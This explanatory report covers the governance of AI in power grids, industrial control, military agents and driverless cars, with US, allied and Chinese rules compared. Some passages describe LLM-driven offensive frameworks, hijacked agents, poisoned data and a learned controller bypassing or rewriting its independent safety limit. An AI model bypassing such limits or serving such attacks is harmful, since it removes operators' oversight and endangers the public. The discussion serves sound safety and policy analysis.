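# Governing AI in transport, energy, communications and military systems, and the case for US-China regulatory cooperation

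## AI in infrastructure and weapons, and the ways of governing it

American federal law defines artificial intelligence (AI) as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. This definition covers both a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand and one that steers a drone. Armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure now use such programs. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as electricity, transport and telecommunications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. According to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, though the new term does not imply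 more-than-human ability.

An AI system's output in a power station or railway can move equipment directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no physical effect until somebody acts on it. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the controller that opens a valve or the circuit that holds a signal at red. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such a control system responding correctly, including bringing equipment to a safe state when something fails. For example, a factory press may stop when a hand crosses a light beam. The safe state depends on the equipment, and an aircraft in flight needs one other than stopping.

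Learned software does not fit this tradition well. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for risk-management advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same response) among the stringent requirements of infrastructure. But the engineers who build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually add randomness so that the answers vary.

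### What the software does

AI can do four different jobs in a physical system: forecasting, advising an operator, controlling equipment, and acting as an agent across several systems.

Forecasting is the most modest of these uses. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for about 90 percent of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with a new forecast every hour. They average the results of seven machine-learning models and add a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather. A wrong forecast may leave the operators with too little power in reserve, but it does not itself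 trip a breaker.

Forecasting models also lose accuracy as the grid gains batteries and customers from one year to the next and no longer matches their training data. This loss, called model drift, can go unnoticed because the models' figures look as exact as before. ERCOT expects to retune its models continuously for this reason.

An advisory system also proposes an action. In a telephone network, an assistant might trace many dropped calls to one failing router and suggest another path for the traffic, which an engineer can accept or reject. Sheh and Stanley include similar diagnostic assistants among their examples, provided the assistant gives reasons that someone can audit.

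When software controls equipment directly, an engineer no longer decides on each action. A driverless car adjusts its steering and brakes many times a second, too often for anyone to approve each movement. Designers can compensate by surrounding the learned software with simpler systems. Sheh and Stanley give the example of a vehicle with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, which follows fixed rules and can overrule the learned software that drives the car.

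An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps on its own, often using other programs as tools. The US military's Agent Network is a recent example. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". By the department's account, they do not select or strike targets autonomously, so they act on their own in gathering information but only advise on the use of force. A useful agent needs access to many systems, and an error or a hijacking can spread to any of them. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies list privilege, meaning what an agent has permission to reach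 and do, among the risks, and advise introducing agents gradually.

A program's role can change without any change to its code. A forecasting program becomes part of a control system when its output directly triggers the switch that starts a generator. An advisory program also becomes part of a control system when operators always follow its advice, even if its official role is only to advise.

### When a person's approval protects anyone

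The usual terms for human control differ in what happens if nobody responds. A system with a human in the loop takes each action only if a person approves it, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes.

Weapons vary in how much they leave to human control. The operator of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision about targets and force. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and the person who activated it may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Such a weapon does not need AI, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target can be enough.

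Rules on AI often require a human in the loop, but this requirement is weak if the person lacks time to think, information from a source other than the machine, or the authority to refuse.

People have the least time to decide how to respond when the attack is also automated. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials on average eight minutes after first infecting a machine, a figure one of its executives cites in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Elastic sells defensive software and so has an interest in stressing the speed of attacks, but an hour would be too long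 even if the true figure were several times higher. Operators of industrial plants face a similar problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, led allied guidance on AI in control systems in December 2025. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

When faults are rare, even an accurate model can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that a model checks 10,000 sensor readings, only one of which shows a real fault. If it catches 99 percent of real faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy readings, it will raise about 100 false alarms for that single fault, and an operator who has dismissed 100 alarms is likely to dismiss the next. When a model is nearly always right, operators can develop the opposite habit, automation bias, which is the tendency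 to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. This happens easily when the output comes without reasons and the operator has no other evidence at hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore recommend training staff to check an AI's output against separate sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They add that people who rely on the software can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand, along with the knowledge they need to challenge the software's output.

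Authority is harder to measure. A shift engineer who must ring two managers before stopping a turbine has a formal veto but cannot use it alone. People also have an incentive to approve what the machine recommends, because they will answer personally for rejecting a recommendation that proves correct but can blame the machine if they approve a bad one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects war to make this worse. He says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that, without defined limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. This is an analyst's expectation, not a finding, but it is consistent with the incentive. A serious rule on human control would have to specify how long the person has to decide, what else they can consult, and what the system does if they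 refuse or do not respond.

### The instruments

Governments, buyers and courts can impose such requirements through eight main instruments, which differ most in what they can force anyone to do.

| Instrument | Who applies it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Government agencies and industry bodies publish it; operators choose whether to follow | Nothing by itself, though a court or a buyer may later use it as a yardstick |
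| Technical standards | Standards bodies write them; regulators or customers adopt them | Particular designs, tests or records, once a law or contract requires the standard |
| Licensing before use | A regulator with power over the product or service | Proof of safety before deployment; the regulator can refuse or withdraw permission |
| Incident reporting | A regulator or security agency | Disclosure after a failure, often by a deadline; it need not stop the system |
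| Procurement terms | The buyer, public or private | Whatever the supplier accepts in the contract, for that sale only |
| Liability | Courts, usually after an injured party sues | Compensation after the harm, and so some caution before it |
| Bans on suppliers | National governments | An end to buying from named firms, sometimes removal of their equipment; no improvement in what replaces it |
| Treaties | The states that join | Conduct by those states, which must usually bind their own companies through domestic law |

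In practice, the same rule can be binding for some organizations and voluntary for others. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that every action under their guidance is voluntary, but CISA also issues binding directives on patching software. Federal civilian agencies must obey these directives, while a private utility may treat them as advice. Standards can also be binding, and they can affect how AI is used without mentioning it. ERCOT must comply with the critical-infrastructure standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and it reports that some definitions in them may need revision before it can move protected computing to the cloud, where other industries do much of their machine learning.

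Procurement deserves more attention because buyers can act without waiting for a legislature. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that infrastructure operators require suppliers to disclose where their products contain AI, warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let operators switch AI features off. They also suggest asking whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier. A large grid company can insist on such terms, but a small water utility buying a standard product has much less bargaining power, so a licensing rule would help it more than procurement terms.

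### How one country's AI can harm another

All but one of these instruments stop at the border, and there are three ways in which the harm may not.

Shared networks and products can spread faults across borders without any hostile intent. Factories and utilities in many countries buy their industrial controllers from the same few manufacturers, and calls and data cross borders all day. If a manufacturer adds a faulty model to a product or sends out a bad update, the fault reaches every customer who installs it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, the agency has told operators to plan for a crisis in which they cannot trust their telecommunications, internet links or vendors, and to be able to run in isolation for weeks or months. Isolation would limit what can spread, but it would not remove an intruder or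 a flawed component already inside.

Cyberattack is the route with the most evidence. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reports that Iran-affiliated groups disrupted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and machines, in several American infrastructure sectors, causing operational disruption and financial losses. The targets included products of the American company Rockwell Automation, the French company Schneider Electric and the German company Siemens. Other intruders seek persistent access to operational technology. A CISA official quoted by Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, named Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state, as one of them.

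AI increases the number of such attempts more than it changes their nature. On 30 November 2026 CISA said that it had responded to numerous American incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, tools that use language models to automate the stages of an attack. According to MeriTalk, CISA said the tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more organisations. CISA gave no count of the incidents, so their scale is hard to judge. Still, Roth seems right that skilled human attackers were scarce and went for valuable targets, whereas cheap computing lets an agent search an obscure utility's systems as thoroughly as a large one's.

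Military misreading is the least documented route and potentially the worst. One side's software might classify an exercise as preparation for an attack, or an autonomous vessel might malfunction near a rival's fleet, whose officers cannot tell whether its behavior was ordered. Faster decisions make both cases worse because they leave the other side less time to check. Liao told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and the US Department of War advertises Agent Network as offering the same advantage. Liao also concedes that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or widening a war are still lacking, so the case for this danger rests on reasoning about incentives rather than past incidents. Misreading can also follow a cyberattack. CISA counts military sites among the critical customers that infrastructure operators should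 identify, and a government that finds an intruder in the grid supplying a naval base may reasonably ask whether the intrusion is espionage or the start of a war.

### Three things that go by the name of cooperation

Governments use the word "cooperation" for arrangements that commit them to very different degrees. Talks commit them to little. Officials exchange views, name a contact or announce a shared principle, and either side can drop the matter without breaking a rule. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Trump and Xi Jinping reached at Shenzhen in November 2026 is still close to this kind of arrangement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Talks are still useful, because an officer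 who can telephone the other side about a drifting vessel is less likely to misread it.

Governments can also adopt compatible rules separately. If two countries each require driverless cars to record the same data before a crash, manufacturers can use one recorder design in both, and investigators in either country can read the data. Neither country has promised the other anything, and either may repeal its rule. This approach requires less trust than a treaty and suits dangers that each government already wants to reduce at home.

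A joint obligation is a promise to another state. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, a state that accepts a protocol owes compliance to the others that have accepted it. Such promises are slow to obtain because the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out. In November 2026 its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A joint obligation also requires verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. This is much harder for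 software than for a minefield, because an operator can switch a weapon from human approval to automatic fire without any visible change.

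## Power grids and other industrial control systems

Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe the computers in a power station, factory or waterworks as a stack of levels. The bottom level holds the devices connected directly to the physical process, and the top holds the office systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) to show where AI already runs or could run.

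| Level | Equipment | Typical place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Supplies the data on which models train |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory software for one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
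| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for a whole plant, including its archive of readings | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | Language models and agents, often working on data exported from below |

A mistake at Level 1 can move a valve in a fraction of a second, while a mistake at Level 4 usually has to pass through a person or another program first. The agencies therefore want the control network to send data out to the AI, and they advise against giving the AI a standing connection into the network. An intruder who hijacks the AI then has no path into the plant. But this design also prevents the AI from controlling anything, so a company that wants an office-level agent to adjust equipment must open an inbound connection.

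Suppliers are also putting AI into grid devices such as electricity meters. Itron, an American meter maker, is adding NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can forecast load and detect faults at the meter. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) describe this project in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the US Department of Energy. A model in a meter responds faster than one in a distant data centre, but the utility must monitor and update millions of copies.

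### One turn of the grid-control cycle

Supply on a power grid must match demand from second to second. Control rooms keep the two in balance by repeating a cycle of six steps, and machine learning can be used in each step.

The cycle starts with sensors in substations, which report voltages, currents and switch positions, typically every four seconds. More precise instruments called phasor measurement units report about thirty times a second. Learned models search these readings for anomalies and must distinguish real disturbances from broken sensors. Stewart and colleagues explain that a dip in voltage and frequency across the whole system is probably real, whereas a dip at one sensor may only be a bad reading. A general-purpose model could also misclassify a fall of 0.2 hertz as noise, although it is a major event on a 60-hertz grid.

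No grid has a sensor everywhere, so state estimation software calculates the most likely voltages and flows across the network from incomplete and noisy readings. The current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out, so a reading that breaks this rule is easy to notice. Researchers have proposed using generative models to fill in values where no sensor exists. But these values are informed guesses, so the operator cannot use them as independent evidence to check the other readings.

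The control room forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms, using models like those run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. A dispatch program uses these forecasts to choose the cheapest combination of power stations that can meet demand without overloading a line. Neural networks can approximate this program's answers much faster than the program can calculate them. In some designs, the neural network proposes a dispatch and a conventional physics calculation verifies it before anyone acts on it.

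Before relying on the plan, the operators run a contingency check, in which software simulates the loss of each large generator or line in turn and tests whether the remaining equipment could carry the load. Finally, a person acts on the results, often with the help of more software. ERCOT expects real-time recommendations to let its operators make faster and better-informed decisions. California's grid operator is piloting Genie, an assistant that extracts the important details from free-form outage reports and matches them with weather and equipment data.

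An early error can go undetected through all the later steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line can carry 420 MW and that its sensor has stuck at 300 MW while the true flow has risen to 400 MW. Readings from neighbouring lines would normally expose the fault, but a learned filter discards them because sensors in that area were unreliable in the year its training data came from. The dispatch program calculates 120 MW of spare capacity and sends another 100 MW down the line. The contingency check uses the same false estimate and passes the plan. The line is then carrying 500 MW, which is 80 MW over its limit, while the operator's screen still shows 300 MW.

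The first device to respond correctly may be the protective relay on the line, which measures the current directly and opens the breaker. The contingency check failed because it used the same data as the program it was supposed to check. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by feeding false readings into the cycle, without tampering with the AI model.

### How drift uses up reserves

Demand forecasts are never exact, so operators keep spare capacity in reserve. The reserve falls short when demand exceeds the forecast by more than that spare capacity. The expected number of hours per year when this happens is the probability of an error that large in a given hour, multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year.

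The figures below are hypothetical. They assume a reserve of 1,500 MW and normally distributed forecast errors that initially have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 500 MW. Drift could then raise the standard deviation to 750 MW, or leave it unchanged and make the model underestimate demand by 250 MW on average.

| Forecast | Average size of error | Chance of a shortfall in any hour | Shortfall hours a year | Average depth of a shortfall |
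|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 399 MW | 0.13% | about 12 | about 140 MW |
| Wider errors | 598 MW | 2.28% | about 199 | about 280 MW |
| Steady underestimate | 448 MW | 0.62% | about 54 | about 160 MW |

When the spread of the errors grows by half, the shortfall hours rise almost seventeenfold. A reserve of 1,500 MW covers errors of up to three standard deviations before the drift but only two afterwards, and on a bell curve errors beyond two standard deviations are far more common than errors beyond three. The steady underestimate is harder to notice because it raises the average error by only 12 percent, which a manager could attribute to an unusual season, yet it makes shortfalls more than four times as frequent. An operator who tracks only the average error can therefore miss most of the danger. Restoring the original level of risk would take 2,250 MW of reserves for the wider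 errors and 1,750 MW for the underestimate.

A shortfall does not necessarily cause a blackout, because the operator can import power, pay large customers to use less or, as a last resort, cut off districts in rotation. But the bell curve probably makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. Storms and heat waves produce more extreme errors than the curve predicts, and in consecutive hours, so twelve hours of shortfall may all fall within one day.

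Data centres are a new reason to expect drift in models that forecast electricity demand. Demand has traditionally followed the weather and the time of day, but Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's load depends on what its users and AI systems are computing. A model trained before the data centres arrived had no examples of this behaviour in its training data.

### The allied guidance of December 2025

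Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, issued guidance on using AI in industrial control systems. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build oversight and failsafes into the system.

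The agencies tell operators to decide first whether using AI is justified, by asking whether established technology would do the job. In their example, a fictional company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company must set targets in advance, such as 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and require that false alarms be rare. A wrong prediction might lead staff to replace a part too early, which is a tolerable mistake. For a similar system, the agencies suggest read-only access to plant data, a statistical test that flags unusual predictions, and a log of every input and output.

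Their table of risks has ten entries. Several concern the model itself: poor training data, drift, decisions that nobody can explain, and unreliable or invented output. Two concern the staff, who may be overwhelmed by false alarms or come to depend on the software. Others arise when a company connects AI to an existing plant. Old equipment may use incompatible data formats, the added complexity creates new ways for the system to fail, and attackers gain new targets. The table also lists regulatory compliance, since an operator may have to produce an audit trail for a decision that it cannot reconstruct.

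The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Such models can produce a plausible but false answer, and an operator who acts on it could damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. The advice concerns decisions, so it does not rule out using a model to search manuals or draft a maintenance schedule. But a model that only searches manuals can still make a decision in effect, if an engineer follows a false instruction it gives. Southern California Edison, a large utility, has given its network engineers a chatbot that retrieves answers from its telecommunications manuals, and Stewart and colleagues warn that errors in such technical guidance could have serious consequences.

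CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it. Operators should log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of a person or an ordinary program. They should also define safe operating limits and set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI. Where AI actively changes control logic, the agencies want a safety threshold or a separate sensor to trigger mandatory human intervention. Operators should test the AI on purpose-built equipment first and in the working plant last.

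The failsafe measures are based on the assumption that the AI will eventually fail. Each plant should be able to bypass or replace it and return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff must also add the new kinds of failure to their safety procedures and cyber incident plans. But operators have little to measure themselves against. The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing, that AI may not meet the safety certification industrial plants require, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for this setting.

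### What an independent safety controller can limit

Industrial plants can use the same kind of fixed-rule controller that overrules the learned software in a driverless car. Suppose a learned controller adjusts a boiler's fuel supply to get the most steam per tonne of fuel. A separate safety controller, with its own pressure sensor, shuts the fuel valve if the pressure reaches 60 bar. The learned controller can still set the fuel supply badly, but only while the pressure is below that limit.

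This arrangement makes the safety case much easier to prove, because engineers can test one sensor, one rule and one valve, whereas nobody can test every response of a large neural network. Engineers must also allow for delay. If the pressure can rise by 2 bar a second and the valve takes 3 seconds to close, the pressure may reach 66 bar when the system trips at 60 bar. The vessel must then withstand more than 66 bar, or the engineers must lower the threshold.

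The protection depends on the two controllers being independent. If both read the same faulty sensor, they will fail together, as the dispatch program and the contingency check did in the stuck-reading example. The learned controller must also be unable to reopen the valve or rewrite the 60-bar setting. CISA and ASD's ACSC list bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of adding AI to operational technology, and a bypass here would leave the learned controller with no outer limit.

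Even a sound safety controller does not prevent harm that occurs within its limits. The learned controller might swing the pressure between 40 and 59 bar all day without tripping the valve, and wear out the metal years early. It might also operate so close to the threshold that shutdowns become frequent and staff are tempted to raise the threshold.

Grids pose a harder problem, because disconnecting equipment to protect it also cuts off someone's power. If one line trips, its flow moves to other lines, which may then trip too. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI in protective relays could cause such cascading outages by making wrong decisions, and that many AI systems reacting identically at the same time could destabilise the grid's frequency or voltage. Sometimes a blackout is the safe state. Californian utilities cut power in dry, windy weather so that their lines do not start wildfires.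 A designer who automates this choice has to decide beforehand when a fire risk outweighs the harm of an outage, including to people who depend on electric medical equipment.

For grid software, Stewart and colleagues recommend a manual override, a rule-based backup, and watchdog programs that monitor the AI's input data and processing time. The system should return control to people or to fixed rules when the AI's output leaves the expected range or its confidence score is low. The output check is more dependable, because a model that has drifted may give a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

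They also propose that the AI only make suggestions during a trial, and that utilities then automate specific functions once it meets a clear standard, such as being right 99 percent of the time. That standard would be too weak for many control tasks. A program that issues an instruction every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so at 99 percent accuracy it would make about three mistakes daily. The seriousness of the mistakes matters more than the percentage, and a quiet trial period may include none of the emergencies in which a mistake would be worst. This is also a reason to doubt their suggestion that utilities can relax the rule-based checks as trust grows, since a long run of good results in ordinary weather is weak evidence of how the AI would perform in an ice storm.

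### Which grid uses carry the most risk

The Idaho assessment ranks grid applications by the damage that would follow if their AI failed or was attacked. Stewart and colleagues considered how ten known weaknesses of machine-learning systems, such as manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, could affect each application. They judged the effects by nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff could still understand the system.

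Predicting maintenance needs ranked lowest in risk. Locating faults ranked moderate to high because a wrong location delays repairs. Autonomous grid control ranked highest because an attacker who falsified frequency data could make the system split the grid unnecessarily.

The assessment also rates the consequences for a utility of going without AI, which most safety guidance leaves out. These ratings put the applications in a different order. The consequences are high for fault detection, because crews working by hand may be too slow in a widespread emergency or miss a fallen line in fire country. They are only moderate for autonomous control and low for predictive maintenance. Together, the two rankings make a stronger case for using AI to find faults than for letting it control the grid by itself. This conclusion is tentative because the ratings are the researchers' own judgments of severity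 and don't account for how often each failure would occur. The researchers add that the same application could deserve a different rating at another utility.

Evidence from working systems is thin. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, so that crews can replace them first. The system also reroutes power and isolates problems automatically, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. These figures come without a comparison group, so it is hard to know how many of the outages would have occurred without the system. Stewart and colleagues count it as a success for closed-loop optimization, in which software acts on the grid without waiting for a person, but say the industry still approaches full autonomy cautiously.

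Smaller utilities may meet these risks first. Stewart and colleagues note that many of them have adopted cloud computing faster than large companies because regulators watch them less closely, and expect the same to happen with AI. They also cite research by RAND, an American policy institute, finding that operators can make misaligned decisions when only some of them have AI assistance. Because neighbouring utilities share one electrical system, a cautious utility cannot fully protect itself from a careless one.

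### China's programme

China has set national targets for adopting AI in energy. In September 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning ministry, and the National Energy Administration issued their *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of "AI Plus" Energy*. The agencies called for at least five specialised large models to be in extensive use across the grid, power generation, coal, oil and gas by 2027, along with more than ten demonstration projects. They want China to lead the world in energy applications of AI by 2030.

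China's two big grid companies had started earlier. China Southern Power Grid launched a large model for the electricity industry in 2023, and State Grid, which serves most of the country, followed with one called Guangming in December 2024. The companies describe these models as aids to work such as equipment inspection, planning and dispatch. Their announcements are evidence of what they intend, but provide little evidence of how much authority the software has in a control room.

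China also has a binding rule that is relevant to AI, although it was not designed for it. The commission's regulation on the security of power monitoring systems, revised with effect from January 2025, requires grid companies and generators to separate their production-control networks from their management networks with one-way isolation devices. This is close to the outward-only data flow that the allied agencies recommend. Chinese and Western engineers therefore already agree on a substantial point of design, even though their governments disagree over equipment such as Chinese-made inverters.

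### Which of these documents bind anyone

The allied guidance is voluntary, and the Idaho assessment is a research paper whose recommendations utilities may ignore. Stewart and colleagues report that no widespread regulation covers AI in the American electricity sector, and they expect standards to lag behind adoption.

The advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is at an even earlier stage. The plan by Sheh and Stanley is to adapt the institute's general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure, in a version called a profile. The profile would cover rigorous testing, graceful failure and resistance to attack, and would help operators state their requirements to suppliers. The institute's page on the profile, last updated on 7 April 2026, offered the concept note and an invitation to join a discussion group, but no public draft. Use of the finished profile would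 be voluntary.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has more power, since utilities on the high-voltage grid must obey its reliability standards. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations was not a standard and was not binding. Stewart and colleagues list it among the reports that helped the industry identify common mistakes, and they cite NERC for a warning that operators often assume an AI reasons as they do. An operator who believes this may expect the software to notice something that would be obvious to a colleague. In March 2026, Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees NERC's standards in Texas, gave a talk, also non-binding, on grid uses of AI and ways to reduce their risks.

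NERC's binding cybersecurity standards leave gaps for AI because they were not written with drift or poisoned training data in mind. NERC plans new mandatory standards, but these address AI as a source of electricity demand. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC proposes a category called "Computational Load Entity" for certain large consumers with a material effect on the grid. Such standards could make a data centre's demand easier to predict, but they would not govern a model that controls a substation.

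China's *Opinions* impose no specific penalty for unsafe AI, but the executives of a state-owned grid company have good reason to meet targets set by the ministries above them. This mainly pushes them to adopt AI, while China's binding rule on network separation limits what the adopted systems can reach. In the European Union, the AI Act will impose duties on AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply. An American utility that wants to have a learned controller run a substation must meet the general reliability and security standards that apply to it, but no federal regulator has to approve the model first.

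## Cars, aircraft, ships and trains

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, and Chinese regulators use a similar scale. The levels describe how the system and the person divide the work of driving, not how safe the car is.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
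| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

At Level 2 the person is still the driver. Chinese carmakers made this less clear with labels such as "L2.9", which Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) describes as claims that nobody had to verify. Level 3's weakness is that it relies on someone who has stopped watching the road to take over at short notice. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) operate at Level 4.

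### From sensor to brake

A driverless car repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. Perception software, usually built from neural networks, turns their signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead. Other software finds the car's position on a detailed map. A prediction model estimates where each object will move next. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering and braking commands. Some developers train one large network to do most of this work, which makes it harder to trace an error to a particular step.

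A delay in detecting an obstacle lengthens a car's stopping distance. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second (45 mph), takes 0.3 seconds to detect an obstacle and start braking, and then slows by 6 metres a second every second. It needs about 39 metres to stop. If the perception software takes one second longer to recognise the obstacle, the car needs about 59 metres.

Developers define the conditions in which a system may drive, such as types of road, speeds, weather and areas of a city. These conditions are called its operational design domain. Writing "freeways" in the definition is much easier than listing everything that can happen on one. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that three cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day another Waymo tried to pass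 police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June over similar errors, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so its first correction had not been enough.

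When a Level 4 system fails or leaves its domain, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. A car with a broken sensor might pull over, or stop in its lane if it cannot find the edge of the road. Stopping in the lane ends the danger from faulty driving, but it can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision. The fallback also has to work without whatever has just failed, which may be the mobile connection to the company's staff.

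### How each country admits driverless cars

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale, but it can test them later, investigate defects and order recalls. Its standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags, but not how well software drives, so a company can add a driverless system to an otherwise compliant car without NHTSA's permission.

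A car without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify because US safety standards assume a driver. The brake standard requires a foot pedal, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, and a tyre label must go on the "driver's side", according to National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026). NHTSA has proposed changing both rules and can grant exemptions in the meantime. On 30 July 2026 it gave Amazon's Zoox the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi, on conditions that let the agency adjust what Zoox may do as the technology matures. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Zoox still needs state permits, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

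After automated cars launch, NHTSA learns about them mainly through a standing order that requires companies to report crashes. The agency can also act quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin.

US states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and California has the most detailed rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes regulations that require a company to test first with a safety driver and then without one, for 50,000 miles at each stage. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New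 AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since 1 July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and that the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours.

In China, the government must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology conditionally approved the country's first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, for use on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Robotaxis operate through local pilots, and each city decides where and how a company can run them. Beijing's pilot zone has more than 1,500 automated vehicles, including delivery vans and street sweepers, and they have covered over 70 million kilometres, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026).

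China is also adding a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which the ministry announced on 4 August 2026. 24 часа's *Китай представи стандарт за безопасност на системите за автономно шофиране* reports that the standard requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, and that it excludes automatic parking. The system must match the safety of human drivers and, if the car has a backup driver, monitor whether that person is ready to take over. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* notes that the standard followed a UN regulation that China had supported.

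| Rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US equipment standards and crash-reporting order | In force |
| US federal standard for driving performance | In preparation; NHTSA announced a three-year data project in July |
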